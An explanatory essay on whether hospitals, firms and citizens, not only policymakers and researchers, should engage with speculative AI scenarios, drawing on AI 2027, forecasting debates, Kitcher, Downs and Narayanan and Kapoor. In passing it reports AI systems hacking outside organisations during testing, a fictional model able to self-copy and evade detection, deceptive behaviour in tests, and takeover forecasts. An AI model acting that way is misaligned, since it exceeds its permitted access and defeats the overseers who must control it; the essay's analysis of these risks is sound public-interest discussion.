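# Who should engage with speculative AI scenarios: policymakers, researchers and ordinary organisations

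## What the question is and whom it concerns

Speculative AI scenarios are written accounts of futures in which artificial intelligence remakes the economy or escapes human control. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call a risk "speculative" if it may turn out to be zero. For years such scenarios circulated mainly among specialists. Reporter.gr's *Έτσι θα τελειώσει ο κόσμος* (2026), a Greek article relaying Washington Post reporting, describes a 2015 conference of about 80 guests where the philosopher Nick Bostrom's arguments about superintelligent machines were central. The guests included the co-founders of the AI company DeepMind and three people who later helped found OpenAI. By September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Stephen Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, were speaking at the same Washington event about AI as a possible threat to humanity. People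 now disagree about how much wider the audience should be, and whether a manager or voter with no part in building or regulating AI has reason to spend time on these scenarios.

Suppose a trustee of a general hospital adds two pages to the papers for the next board meeting. They come from *AI 2027* (2025), a story by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues about how superhuman AI might arrive. In the passage, set in January 2027, the safety team of a fictional American company finds that a model named Agent-2 might be able to hack into servers, install copies of itself and avoid detection if it ever escaped. The finding doesn't show whether the model would try to do this. The agenda also includes a contract for software that drafts discharge letters and a budget that doesn't balance. The chair has to decide whether to give the two pages any time. That is hard partly because nobody has said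 whether the board would be discussing the odds that the story comes true, the credibility of the people who wrote it, or what the hospital would do if its computers stopped working.

### The terms

The field has several overlapping words for the AI in such a story. *Transformative AI* names a size of effect. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, trace the term to Holden Karnofsky, who in 2016 defined it as AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or the industrial revolution. A system could do that without resembling a human mind. Modellers often turn the definition into a number, such as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. (The report by Sarma and colleagues, from the American research organisation RAND, reviews other people's forecasts. Language models drafted most of its prose, and the researchers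 checked it.)

*Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, is AI that matches people across most cognitive work. Authors differ on which work and which people. Sarma and colleagues mean systems that do most economically valuable work at least as well as humans. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues instead use psychologists' tests of reasoning, memory and perception. By that measure, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 scored 57 percent. *Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive task. It remains hypothetical, and Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence* notes that there is no universally agreed technical threshold for its arrival.

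Forecasts about AI can differ by decades depending on how the question is worded. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. One reason for such gaps is that a capability can exist inside the company that built it long before it spreads into products, and spread into products before it affects wages or output. A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right. Nobody knows how long the lag will be. Sarma and colleagues point out that American manufacturing took two to four decades to turn electrification into sector-wide productivity gains, whereas ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. A hospital normally encounters AI when a vendor sells it a product, but it can't count on having until then to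 prepare, because an escaped system, or one controlled by criminals, could affect it whether or not it had bought anything.

By late 2026 AI systems solve advanced problems in mathematics and science, write code and act as agents, carrying out tasks on a computer instead of only answering questions, though they still make basic errors in longer projects. Press accounts from late November conflict on what they have achieved in mathematics. Raj (2026), in *Superintelligence is arriving*, reported that a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic claimed a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with its model Claude and still under scrutiny, while Outlook India described an improvement to a related bound and called the hypothesis unsolved. In July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had hacked into three outside organisations during testing, and OpenAI disclosed that its system had hacked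 into the servers of the start-up Hugging Face. The Korea Times' *AI industry debate* (2026) discusses these incidents alongside the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which found early signs of the relevant abilities but not at levels that could enable a loss of control. That finding dates from February, before the break-ins came to light. Forecasts of what comes next differ greatly. The researchers' estimate is 2047, while the median on the public forecasting site Metaculus was about 2033 in early 2026, for a lower bar. In November, after the evaluation group METR reported on AI research inside Anthropic, several forecasters moved their dates much closer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, writes that the researcher Paul Christiano now sees a possible AI takeover within six to twelve months. Mowshowitz himself puts the chance of AI that can take over AI research in 2027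 at not far below half. Many sceptics have not changed their views, and TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) reports that Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks the risk of an unstoppable takeover is overblown.

### Forecasts, scenarios and proposals

A *forecast* is a claim about how likely an event is, or when it will happen, that someone can later score. The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind *AI 2027*, publishes such forecasts. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), its director Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. He counts an automated coder as having arrived when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Nobody can score the forecast yet because that date is still in the future.

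A *scenario* is a detailed account of one way the future could go, not necessarily the most likely one. CFG, a European think tank, set out five, arranged by how fast AI progresses and how concentrated the most advanced development is. The first is a plateau, in which a "data wall" holds progress back. The five futures exclude one another, but a planner can still learn something from each.

*AI 2027* is harder to classify because Kokotajlo and colleagues offered a scenario as a prediction. They wrote that their goal was "predictive accuracy" and that they were recommending nothing. They drew on extrapolated trends, about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from over 100 people, but they did not expect events to follow the scenario. Each detail added to a scenario makes it less likely that all of it will come true, and they compared the task to predicting the course of a third world war in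 2027. It is probably fairest to read the work as a best guess about the order and pace of events.

The year in the title is also easy to misread. In November 2025 the group added a note saying that 2027 had been their modal year for AGI, the single most likely one, and that their medians were somewhat later. A median is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. It can fall well after the mode when a forecast has a long tail of later dates. For example, someone who gives 2027 a 20 percent chance and spreads the rest thinly over the next few decades has a mode of 2027 and a much later median. A trustee who tells the board that "the experts expect this in 2027" has mistaken the mode for the median.

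In July 2026 the same group, the AI Futures Project, published a scenario with a different purpose. *AI 2040: Plan A* is "a recommendation, not a prediction". ITmedia, a Japanese technology news site, describes its stages. The United States and China agree in 2029 to pause the development of new models, while existing ones stay in use. By 2030 most countries have joined a consortium that manages AI development. For the rest of the decade the consortium holds AI at the level of top human experts while researchers learn to train honest systems and to verify that they are safe. It lets AI advance to superintelligence only from 2040. According to the group, superintelligence would have come in 2030 without that intervention.

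So 2040 is the date the group wants, not the date it expects. The proposal does contain forecasts, including the 2030 date and the conditional claim that AI would do about 85 percent of work by 2035 under the plan. But the main questions to ask of a proposal are whether it would work and who would carry it out. *Plan A* gives the leading roles to the American and Chinese governments, and none to a hospital board as such. With the January 2027 passage, the board can at least ask how likely something like it is and what it would mean for the wards.

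### The groups and their edges

One commenter on the *AI 2040* thread of the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, had "always struggled to understand who these are supposed to be for" and suspected that much of the piece was too strange to persuade politicians.

The obvious audience is *policymakers*, meaning the legislators, ministers, regulators and officials whose decisions on AI bind other people. The next is *researchers*, both those who build frontier models (the most capable general-purpose systems) and those who study or forecast them. AI companies also belong in this second group, though the fit is imperfect because their executives lobby governments too. These two groups have done most of the organised work so far. AI Futures Project, a nonprofit, has run its four-hour tabletop exercise over 30 times, and its *About Us* page lists researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google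 DeepMind, congressional staffers and journalists among past participants. Sarma and colleagues address their recommendations mainly to American government bodies, research funders, academics, AI laboratories and forecasting organisations.

An *ordinary organisation* is a firm, public service or charity of any size that uses AI or is affected by it, but doesn't build frontier models or make AI policy. A hospital qualifies, and so does a bank with 200,000 employees.

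Some bodies fit more than one of these categories. A city council is an ordinary organisation when it buys a chatbot to answer questions about refuse collection, but a minor policymaker when it votes on rules for its own police's use of AI. An insurer has to price losses that have not happened yet, so forecasting AI-enabled cyberattacks is close to its usual work. Although it makes no law, it also regulates its clients in effect if it refuses cover to those without tested backups.

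A power-grid operator may use less AI than the insurer does, but its failures spread to others. 24tv.ua's *Техногіганти вже готуються до катастрофи через ШІ*, a Ukrainian report that relays the broadcaster ERR, names a large cyberattack that takes down banking, the internet, electricity and water as the catastrophe considered most probable. This third-hand account of expert opinion deserves little weight as a forecast, but it shows why a grid operator might have reason to study scenarios that a furniture maker could skip. A professional body, such as a college of surgeons, is a borderline case for another reason. It treats no patients and passes no statutes, but its standards can decide what thousands of members do with AI. For all four, it seems better to go by the decision the organisation faces than by what kind of organisation it is.

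*Citizens* form a further group. The case for telling managers about long-run risks rests on their having a budget, staff and a duty to keep a particular service running. Citizens as such have none of these, but they have a vote, and a stake in the outcome whether or not they ever use AI at work. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says that "society must answer" the question of how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, which is a claim about citizens and gives a hospital's managers nothing to do. A text can support one case without the other. ITWeb's *We need AI governance, not superintelligence hype*, an opinion piece of October 2026, argues for attention to present failures and expresses distrust of talk about superintelligence, but it also argues that workers, affected communities and elected representatives should help set priorities for AI safety.

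### What "engagement" can mean

People who ask whether a hospital should "engage" with AI scenarios may mean any of four tasks. The grouping below is meant to help answer this question and is not established in the literature.

*Forecasting* means producing the claims. Someone on the board would estimate the probability that an AI system escapes human control by the end of 2028. *Assessment* means judging other people's claims. The board would ask how Kokotajlo and colleagues reached their dates, whether the survey's 2047 and Metaculus's 2033 refer to the same thing, and whom to believe.

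*Preparation* means planning for what a forecast or scenario describes. The board would want to know how long the wards could run on paper records and who may order the network shut down. It can plan for this without deciding how likely the scenario is. Sarma and colleagues observe that defence planners work out responses to a crisis without waiting to agree on its odds. Reporter.gr mentions a similar argument in favour of the extinction scenarios, that governments can use them as simulation exercises even if they are poor predictions.

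*Awareness*, the least demanding form of engagement, means knowing that the forecasts and scenarios exist and roughly what they contain. Many people outside the two expert groups already have it. According to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a notice on the Effective Altruism Forum, the 2025 scenario has had millions of readers, including the American vice president, J. D. Vance.

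People easily mistake an argument about one task for an argument about another. A chair who objects that the board consists of doctors and accountants, who cannot predict AI, has given a decent reason not to forecast, but the objection has no bearing on whether the wards could manage three days without computers. Similarly, a trustee who shows that a cyberattack would hurt patients has made a case for preparation, which the board could accept in full without forming any view on when AGI will arrive.

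### The two positions

One side holds that thinking about transformative AI is a job for governments and technical experts. On this view, hospitals, firms, schools and citizens should focus on the AI they already use, and on who approves it, who checks its outputs and who is responsible for its mistakes.

The other side holds that managers and the public also need to know about long-run risks, because they bear the consequences, do much of the defensive work and give policymakers their mandate. On this view, the hospital board can leave the forecasting to others, but it should know what the forecasts describe and plan for the disruption that would affect the hospital.

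## The argument for leaving forecasts to policymakers and researchers

People who think a hospital can leave transformative AI to others rarely set out the whole argument. It usually appears as a remark in a text about something else. What follows is therefore a reconstruction from authors who each defend a part of it, several of whom would reject the conclusion. It has four premises:

1. Forecasting transformative AI takes specialist knowledge.
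2. Only governments and AI developers can do much to change the outcome.
3. Everyone else has limited attention, and better uses for it.
4. What the specialists conclude reaches everyone else through rules, standards and guidance.

If all four premises are true, the hospital board can drop the two pages of *AI 2027* from its agenda and lose nothing, because anything it has to do will arrive as a regulation, a purchasing standard or a letter from the health ministry. The premise about rules and guidance matters most. Without it, the other three show only that the board is badly placed to study a danger that could still hurt the hospital.

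### Who holds which premise

Forecasting AI progress requires specialist knowledge. For example, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, ask whether AI systems that do AI research could make years of progress in months. Their co-authors include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. The answer depends largely on what they call r, the returns to research effort. Once AI does all the research, each advance enlarges the automated workforce, but further advances also become harder to find. Progress speeds up if r is above 1, because the growing workforce more than makes up for the growing difficulty, and slows down if r is below 1.

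Estimates from three subfields of AI research put r between 1.2 and 1.9. At those values the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half, provided r stayed there and nothing else got in the way. Computing power might. If experiments need proportionally more of it as models grow, the limited data suggest that better software alone could not set off the acceleration, and Chan and colleagues think it unclear whether they do. Much of the data that would help, such as how companies divide research spending between people, experiments and AI labour, exists only inside the companies. No hospital finance committee is going to settle this. Most university researchers can't either, so the premise is partly about access and only partly about skill. (Understanding the mechanism is also no guarantee of forecasting well.)

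In *Scenario Planning for an A(G)I Future*, the economist Korinek (2023) concluded that policymakers should have teams of experts repeatedly do scenario planning and update the probabilities as evidence comes in. He proposed three initial scenarios: business as usual, AGI within 20 years and AGI within five. He was highly uncertain, but gave each more than a 10 percent chance.

Chan and colleagues address their recommendations to policymakers, who can change the outcome in ways that a hospital can't. They want governments to consider requiring companies to report how far they have automated their research, placing independent auditors inside some companies, and preparing ways to pause particular workloads in data centres. In September 2025 a forum in the United States Capitol looked for "no-regrets" actions, which are worth taking whatever happens. According to the Federation of American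 Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026), these were actions for the American government. Developers sometimes agree that governments should act. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for governments to play a more substantial role because transparency laws are no longer enough, and it names hospitals among the essential infrastructure that AI-enabled hacking puts at risk.

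The consultancy BCG says more bluntly that company leaders "cannot really prepare for true AGI", meaning a system that matches the best humans at every cognitive skill and quickly absorbs an organisation's unwritten knowledge. BCG argues that such a system would wipe out the value of most office work and that no strategy would help. It advises chief executives to plan instead for AI that remains "jagged", brilliant at some tasks and poor at others. BCG cites Pascal's wager, but its reasoning is simply that if nothing a company does matters in one future, the company should plan for the other. Some caution is warranted because BCG sells advice on that other future. Its definition also excludes threats that companies can prepare for, such as an AI system that falls well short of "true AGI" but could shut down a company's servers.

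Critics of the AI industry defend the premise about attention most clearly. The columnist in ITWeb thinks that recent cases of AI agents behaving unexpectedly may result from excessive permissions, exposed credentials and weak supervision. A hospital's own staff can check for those problems now. AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group, objects that talk of AGI draws attention to imagined catastrophes and away from immediate harms that are harder to quantify. Whether talk of AGI has that effect is an empirical question.

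Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) extends the premise even to specialists. It argues that policymakers and AI researchers should spend most of their time on more urgent risks, though policymakers must still understand the distant one. This advice depended on the danger being remote. In July 2025 the Brookings commentary found "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research at the level of an ordinary human technician. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that by August 2026 AI systems were completing 26 percent of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision. Anthropic measured this itself, but even a much lower figure would undercut the Brookings timetable, so advice about which risks deserve the most attention can become outdated within a year.

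Few authors argue for the premise that specialists' conclusions reach everyone else. The closest statement is in an article published by the World Economic Forum (2018), which calls standards and ethical ground rules "ultimately a job for the entire international community", with research hubs in the lead. The article addresses who should write the rules but gives no evidence that they reach ordinary organisations such as hospitals.

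BCG recounts two events that are better evidence. On June 12, 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its models Mythos 5 and Fable 5, citing the risk of cyberattacks, and later reversed the order. Less than two weeks afterwards, news outlets reported that the White House had asked OpenAI to restrict the release of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI at first gave its flagship version to only about 20 partners vetted by the government. A Portuguese software firm whose product ran on Fable 5 would have felt the effect of the officials' judgement without having forecast anything, which fits the premise. But that effect would have been a sudden loss of service, and the firm might have been glad to know beforehand that such orders were possible.

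Timing is another difficulty. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* reports a common finding of its researchers, that people must develop the tools and plans for a crisis long before it arrives. Chan and colleagues expect an intelligence explosion to move faster than normal policymaking, and note that legal and physical safeguards can take years to establish. If they are right, the letter from the health ministry could come too late to help, even from a capable government.

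Hardly any of these authors accept the conclusion that others can remain ignorant. Chan and colleagues want citizens and civil society to be able to detect and contest harmful uses of AI. TyN Magazine's *Policy makers should plan for superintelligent AI, even if it never happens* assigns governments to monitor progress against benchmarks, but also calls for the debate to spread to legislatures and "societies". A TIME article urging policymakers to act on AGI argues that the public must be informed and involved. BCG tells chief executives that they can't prepare for AGI, but still spends much of its article explaining the debate to them. All of them seem to want other people to know more than the four premises require.

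### The division of cognitive labour

The argument draws some of its appeal from the respectable idea that a community learns more when its members divide the work of inquiry. The philosopher Kitcher (1990) gave this idea a mathematical form in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*. He began with a hypothetical case set in 1787, in which the evidence favours one theory of chemistry over its rival by 51 to 49 and every chemist sensibly works on the favoured theory. An experiment then reverses the odds, and every chemist soon changes sides. Each has behaved reasonably, but a ruler who could assign chemists to theories would have kept some working on each theory.

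His main example is a molecule whose structure many chemists want to know. They can use X-ray photographs, the more promising method, or build models by guesswork. Let s₁ and s₂ be the chances that the methods would succeed given unlimited effort, N the number of chemists, n the number who use X-rays, and k a measure of how quickly a method responds to extra workers. In the simpler of Kitcher's two cases, and assuming that the methods can't both succeed, the community's chance of finding the structure is

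s₁(1 − e^(−kn)) + s₂(1 − e^(−k(N−n))).

This is largest when n = (kN + ln s₁ − ln s₂) / 2k. Both methods should have some chemists whenever ln s₁ − ln s₂ is less than kN, which happens when there are many chemists, when the methods respond quickly to effort, or when one method is not much better than the other.

An invented example shows the size of the effect. Suppose there are 20 chemists, with s₁ = 0.6, s₂ = 0.3 and k = 0.2. If all of them use X-rays, the better method, their chance of success is 59 percent. If 12 use X-rays and eight build models, it is 79 percent. With only three chemists, however, all three should use X-rays, because there are too few of them to divide between the methods.

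Kitcher also asked how chemists might divide themselves well between the two methods if nobody assigned them. Suppose that they care only about winning a prize, and that everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of winning it. Some will then leave the crowded method for the neglected one, where they would have fewer competitors. With the figures above, they settle into groups of 15 and five, which gives the community a 76 percent chance of success, nearly as high as under the ruler's division.

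For AI, this supports keeping several forecasting methods in use, including some that most experts consider inferior. One group might extrapolate trends in what models can do while another builds economic models and a third runs tabletop exercises. Korinek similarly advises economic policymakers to take a "portfolio approach" and warns against planning for a single scenario. Kitcher distinguishes between believing a theory and pursuing it. In the same way, an economist can spend a year working out what AGI in five years would do to wages while thinking that it probably won't arrive that soon.

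The model applies less directly to the hospital board, because it divides labour among chemists and the board is not one of them. The board's position comes up only at the end of Kitcher's essay, where he describes a nested set of problems. A society has to decide how much of its resources to spend on inquiry at all, given everything else it wants, then how to divide those resources among fields, and then how to divide them within each field. On the first question, the argument for specialisation implies that hospitals should supply none of the labour. That seems right for forecasting. In the example, a 21st trained chemist would add only about one percentage point to the chance of success, and a board of doctors and accountants would presumably add less.

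But the model does not justify treating "the specialists" as a single authority. Specialists who divide their labour well will hold different views for a long time, and whoever writes the rules will have to choose among them or pass on the disagreement. The review article *Diversity and the division of cognitive labor* attributes many of the benefits to diversity among the people doing the work, so a field whose members share the same training and employers may get little of the benefit that Kitcher's formulas predict. Kitcher also assumes that his chemists all know how promising each method is, whereas AI forecasters disagree about how promising their methods are. *Division of Cognitive Labor* records that Ryan Muldoon and a colleague have criticised the model.

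### Rational ignorance

Kitcher's theory is about what a community should want from its inquirers. The economist Anthony Downs explained why someone outside such a community might reasonably learn nothing. In *An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy* (1957), he started from the rule that an act is worth doing only if its expected benefit outweighs the resources it takes. A voter might lose a great deal if the wrong party won, but her vote is so unlikely to decide the election that the expected benefit of casting it wisely doesn't justify even an hour of reading. Downs concluded that most citizens who know little about politics are behaving rationally, a condition that economists call *rational ignorance*.

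Downs did not think the result was good. Everyone gains from a well-informed electorate, including people who have read nothing, but no one can create one alone. Because the benefit is *indivisible*, each person has a motive to leave the effort to others, and when everyone does, nobody benefits. Downs added in the book-length version of the theory that elections then fail to reflect the true consent of the governed (quoted on an economics blog by DBx, 2017).

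A trustee who gives up her weekends to study AI policy so that she can vote better is in this position, and so is a single hospital that wants to influence national rules on frontier models. Downs's reasoning gives the hospital's board an excuse for not studying AI policy, but it doesn't apply to the hospital's own backup plans. If the board learns that the wards could lose their computers for three days and stocks paper charts, its patients benefit whatever other hospitals do.

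Downs's theory also leaves room for casual awareness of forecasts. He set aside what he called "free" information, which reaches people through small talk, a newspaper at the barber's or the radio on the way to work. Taking it in uses time, but he counted that time as part of living in a society. His theory therefore gives a trustee no reason to avoid hearing about *AI 2027* from a colleague over lunch.

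Downs argued that lobbyists do become experts because there are few of them in any one policy area, so each can hope to make a difference. Those who can best afford to do so are the people who earn their income in that area, and he therefore expected government to favour producers over consumers. He also expected people trying to persuade others to supply only the facts that help their cause. In AI policy, the obvious candidates for this role are the AI companies, which hold much of the relevant data and have the most to gain or lose. If Downs is right, a hospital has a good reason not to follow AI policy, but it also has a reason to doubt that the resulting rules will serve hospitals.

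### When engagement pays

Downs's rule can be turned into a small calculation. Engaging with a scenario pays when

p × q × B > C,

where p is the probability of the scenario, q the chance that engaging changes what one does, B the loss avoided if it does and the scenario comes true, and C the cost of engaging. Dividing C by q × B gives the break-even probability, above which the effort is worthwhile. Suppose that the scenario is an AI-run cyberattack that disables hospital computers within the next five years. All the figures in the table are invented, and the amounts are in dollars.

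| Who does what | q | B | C | Break-even p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital makes its own forecast | 0.1 | 10 million | 200,000 | 20% |
| Hospital holds a half-day awareness exercise | 0.05 | 10 million | 10,000 | 2% |
| Regulator studies the scenario | 0.1 | 10 billion | 5 million | 0.5% |

Suppose the attack has a 5 percent chance of happening. The hospital's own forecast would cost $200,000 and bring an expected benefit of $50,000. The half-day exercise would cost $10,000 and bring $25,000, while the regulator would spend $5 million and get $50 million. So a hospital can have good reason to leave forecasting to specialists and still have good reason to stay aware of the scenario.

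The best way to challenge this conclusion is probably to dispute q. Plenty of half-day exercises change nothing. If the chance that this one changes what the hospital does is one in 200 instead of one in 20, its break-even probability rises to 20 percent, the same as for the forecast. BCG's claim about "true AGI" amounts to saying that q is zero for firms, in which case preparation would not be worthwhile at any probability. The regulator's result also depends on q, because a regulator without the power or staff to act on what it learns gains little from learning it.

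Using the rule to decide whether to make a forecast is somewhat circular, because the board would need p first. In practice it would borrow a rough figure from someone else, which is a modest form of assessment. A rough figure may be enough, because for the half-day exercise the board needs to know only whether p is above 2 percent. It can leave others to work out whether p is 5 or 15 percent.

The model also leaves out the cost of acting on what the exercise teaches. Suppose that when the exercise changes anything, it leads the hospital to spend $500,000 on backup systems. The hospital pays this whether or not the attack comes. If the exercise has a 5 percent chance of changing anything, its expected cost rises from $10,000 to $35,000, and the break-even probability rises from 2 to 7 percent. But the backups would also help in an ordinary power cut, and the formula counts only the AI scenario.

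The calculation also leaves out effects on other parties. If the hospital closes its emergency department, ambulances go elsewhere, and neighbouring hospitals bear part of the loss. If their share also came to $10 million, the break-even probability for the hospital's own forecast would be 10 percent for the region, but still 20 percent for the hospital if it counted only its own losses. This is Downs's problem of indivisible benefits again, and it suggests that hospitals left to themselves will do somewhat too little.

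Finally, the table assigns the full cost of each forecast to one organisation, though several could share it. If 100 hospitals split the cost, each would pay $2,000 and the break-even probability would drop from 20 percent to 0.2 percent. Even if a shared forecast were half as likely to change what any one hospital did, the break-even probability would be only 0.4 percent. Specialists already do some work of this kind. In December 2025 the International Monetary Fund brought AI experts and economists together for a scenario-planning exercise, and it published the lessons in *Global Economic and Financial Implications of AI*, which any finance ministry can read. Sharing strengthens the case for specialist forecasters, since one good team can serve a hundred boards, but somebody at each hospital has to know that the forecast exists.

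## What makes an AI risk speculative

The break-even rule requires a probability, which the hospital board was going to take from someone else. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think nobody has one worth using for the worst AI scenarios. In a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they discuss catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI system acts against the intentions of its developer or user and causes a disaster. They call this risk speculative, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero, but further observation or research could settle the question.

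### Asteroids and nuclear wars

The asteroid YR4 is a model case of *epistemic* uncertainty, in which the fact exists but the observer doesn't know it. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Unless someone deflected it, it was already going to hit or miss, and the 2 percent reflected only how roughly the astronomers had measured its course. Further measurements resolved the question. A hospital has the same kind of uncertainty about a biopsy result in a sealed envelope.

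Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this with nuclear war. Suppose an analyst puts the chance of a nuclear war in the next decade at 10 percent. More observation now is unlikely to turn that into zero or 100, because the outcome depends on decisions that leaders have not yet made and accidents that have not yet happened. This uncertainty is *stochastic*, as is the hospital's uncertainty about how many people will break a hip next January.

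Narayanan and Kapoor class misalignment with the asteroid as a speculative risk. They discuss an old thought experiment in which an AI system is so intent on making paperclips that it seizes the world's resources to make more. They think the story depends on dubious assumptions about how organisations adopt technology. If a robot sent out for paperclips ignored traffic laws to get them sooner, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with a larger decision. In a more sophisticated version of the worry, a system behaves well in tests and misbehaves once it has power. They accept that leading models have already shown some deception, but they regard it as an engineering problem that developers can work on. They call the risk speculative because research can show whether the assumptions that make it dangerous hold for the systems people build.

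The comparison with YR4 isn't exact, because even if research showed that the assumptions hold, a disaster would still depend on who built such a system and whether anyone stopped it. Suppose, purely for illustration, that there is a 30 percent chance that the assumptions hold, and a 10 percent chance of catastrophe if they do. The overall risk is then 3 percent. A decisive study would change it to zero if the assumptions failed or 10 percent if they held, whereas the astronomers' measurements could only move the chance of a YR4 impact towards zero or 100 percent. The remaining 10 percent risk would resemble the risk of nuclear war, which also depends on what people do.

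A risk can be speculative without being negligible. Astronomers responded to the 2 percent estimate by taking more measurements. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise want policymakers to treat reducing uncertainty as a goal in itself, for example by funding research on how criminals actually use AI.

### Probabilities without grounds

Whether a risk is speculative is a separate question from whether its probability has a sound basis. An impact by the asteroid 2024 YR4 was speculative, but astronomers could estimate its probability well. People confuse the two questions in the AI debate because the same writers raise both about the same forecasts.

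The argument about the numbers comes from Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), which identifies only three ways a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic, including induction and deduction. Induction draws on a *reference class*, a set of similar past events. A car insurer looks at accidents among comparable drivers, and its estimates might vary by 20 percent or so depending on the data it picks, which is good enough for setting premiums. Deduction uses a precise model, as when a poker player works out the odds of a hand. Estimates of the risk from large asteroids combine the two. Astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of recorded small impacts to the rare large ones, and they use data from nuclear tests to help calculate how big an impact would raise enough dust to ruin agriculture worldwide.

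Narayanan and Kapoor argue that estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI have neither kind of support. People have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes, but none of these shows whether anyone can build superintelligent AI or would lose control of it. Some models estimate how much computing AGI would need by comparing it with the human brain, but that comparison depends on doubtful assumptions and doesn't address control. That leaves only the forecaster's personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor describe as "feelings dressed up as numbers".

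Estimates of AI risk vary widely. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament in which participants tried to persuade one another. The median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, and the middle half of the experts ranged from 0.25 to 12 percent. The median among superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, was 0.38 percent. Few people changed their minds, although the organisers offered money for persuading others. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a project in which the institute brought together 22 people chosen because they disagreed. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12 percent.

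The wording of the question can matter even more than the choice of expert. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by the blogger titotal, cites a survey of 912 American college graduates by the same institute. Asked for a percentage, they gave a median of 2 percent for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up, the researchers first mentioned some very unlikely events, such as death by lightning, and then asked for the odds in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, lower by a factor of 600,000. Trained forecasters' answers might change less than those of the public. But a government that commissioned a poll on AI extinction could get almost any answer by choosing the format.

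Forecasters' track records don't validate the estimates either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never reports anything below 1 percent. That forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million danger ten-thousandfold. Even under the more sensitive of two common scoring rules, it would take something like a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the other forecaster was better.

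They object to using extinction forecasts as a basis for public policy, but accept that such forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers. Their reason is that a government that restricts what people may do, for example by banning the open release of AI models, owes those people a justification they could not reasonably reject, and a guess expressed as a precise number doesn't meet that standard. A hospital that stocks paper charts restricts nobody. It also doesn't need the probability of extinction. Its board was trying to estimate the chance that an attack disables its computers, and criminals have attacked hospitals often enough to supply a reference class, though AI may be making it out of date. So the argument, if it works, is a bigger problem for policymakers than for the board, which had hoped to leave the thinking to them.

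### What a number is still good for

Molly Hickman (2024), who disclosed that she worked for Metaculus, replied in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that people make claims about likelihood whether or not they use numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that restricting AI development is likely to increase the risk of extinction, and Hickman asks by how much. She argues that numbers help people find out what they disagree about. In her example, one person puts the chance of extinction from AI at one in a million and another puts it at 10 percent. They then consider an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day. The sceptic gives the attack a 1 percent chance, and would raise the extinction estimate to one in a thousand if it happened. The other person gives it an 80 percent chance, and would raise the estimate only to 10.2 percent. Much of their disagreement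 turns out to be about the cyberattack, which they can both watch for.

The sceptic's figures are inconsistent. A 1 percent chance of having to believe "one in a thousand" means that today's estimate should be at least one in 100,000, which is ten times the sceptic's stated one in a million. Either the starting figure is too low or the planned revision is too large. This error helps Hickman's case, because nobody could have caught it if the sceptic had said "very unlikely" and promised to become "more worried".

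She also points out that forecasts can show a change of mood before commentators agree that there has been one. In December 2021 Metaculus asked whether Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. The community's estimate of the probability was 34 percent on 15 December, 45 percent in late January and 70 percent on 11 February. Russia invaded on 24 February, two weeks after Al Jazeera published an article headed "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine".

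That example supports forecasting in general more than it supports forecasts of extinction. Invasions have happened before, and anyone could score this question within about a year, whereas nobody would be left to score a correct forecast of extinction. Hickman seems to allow for this when she says that the exact spread of extinction estimates matters less to policymakers than identifying the precursors of a catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor endorse forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects. Both sides therefore support putting numbers on events that someone will observe, and they disagree mainly about whether the extinction figure adds anything. It is useful for communication, but in a cost-benefit calculation a figure that ranges from 0.12 to 20 percent can justify almost any policy, so Narayanan and Kapoor are more convincing on that use.

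### Three objections from the AI Futures Project

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, argues that the line between speculative and other risks is incoherent, and that neglecting speculative risks would be a mistake even if the line were clear.

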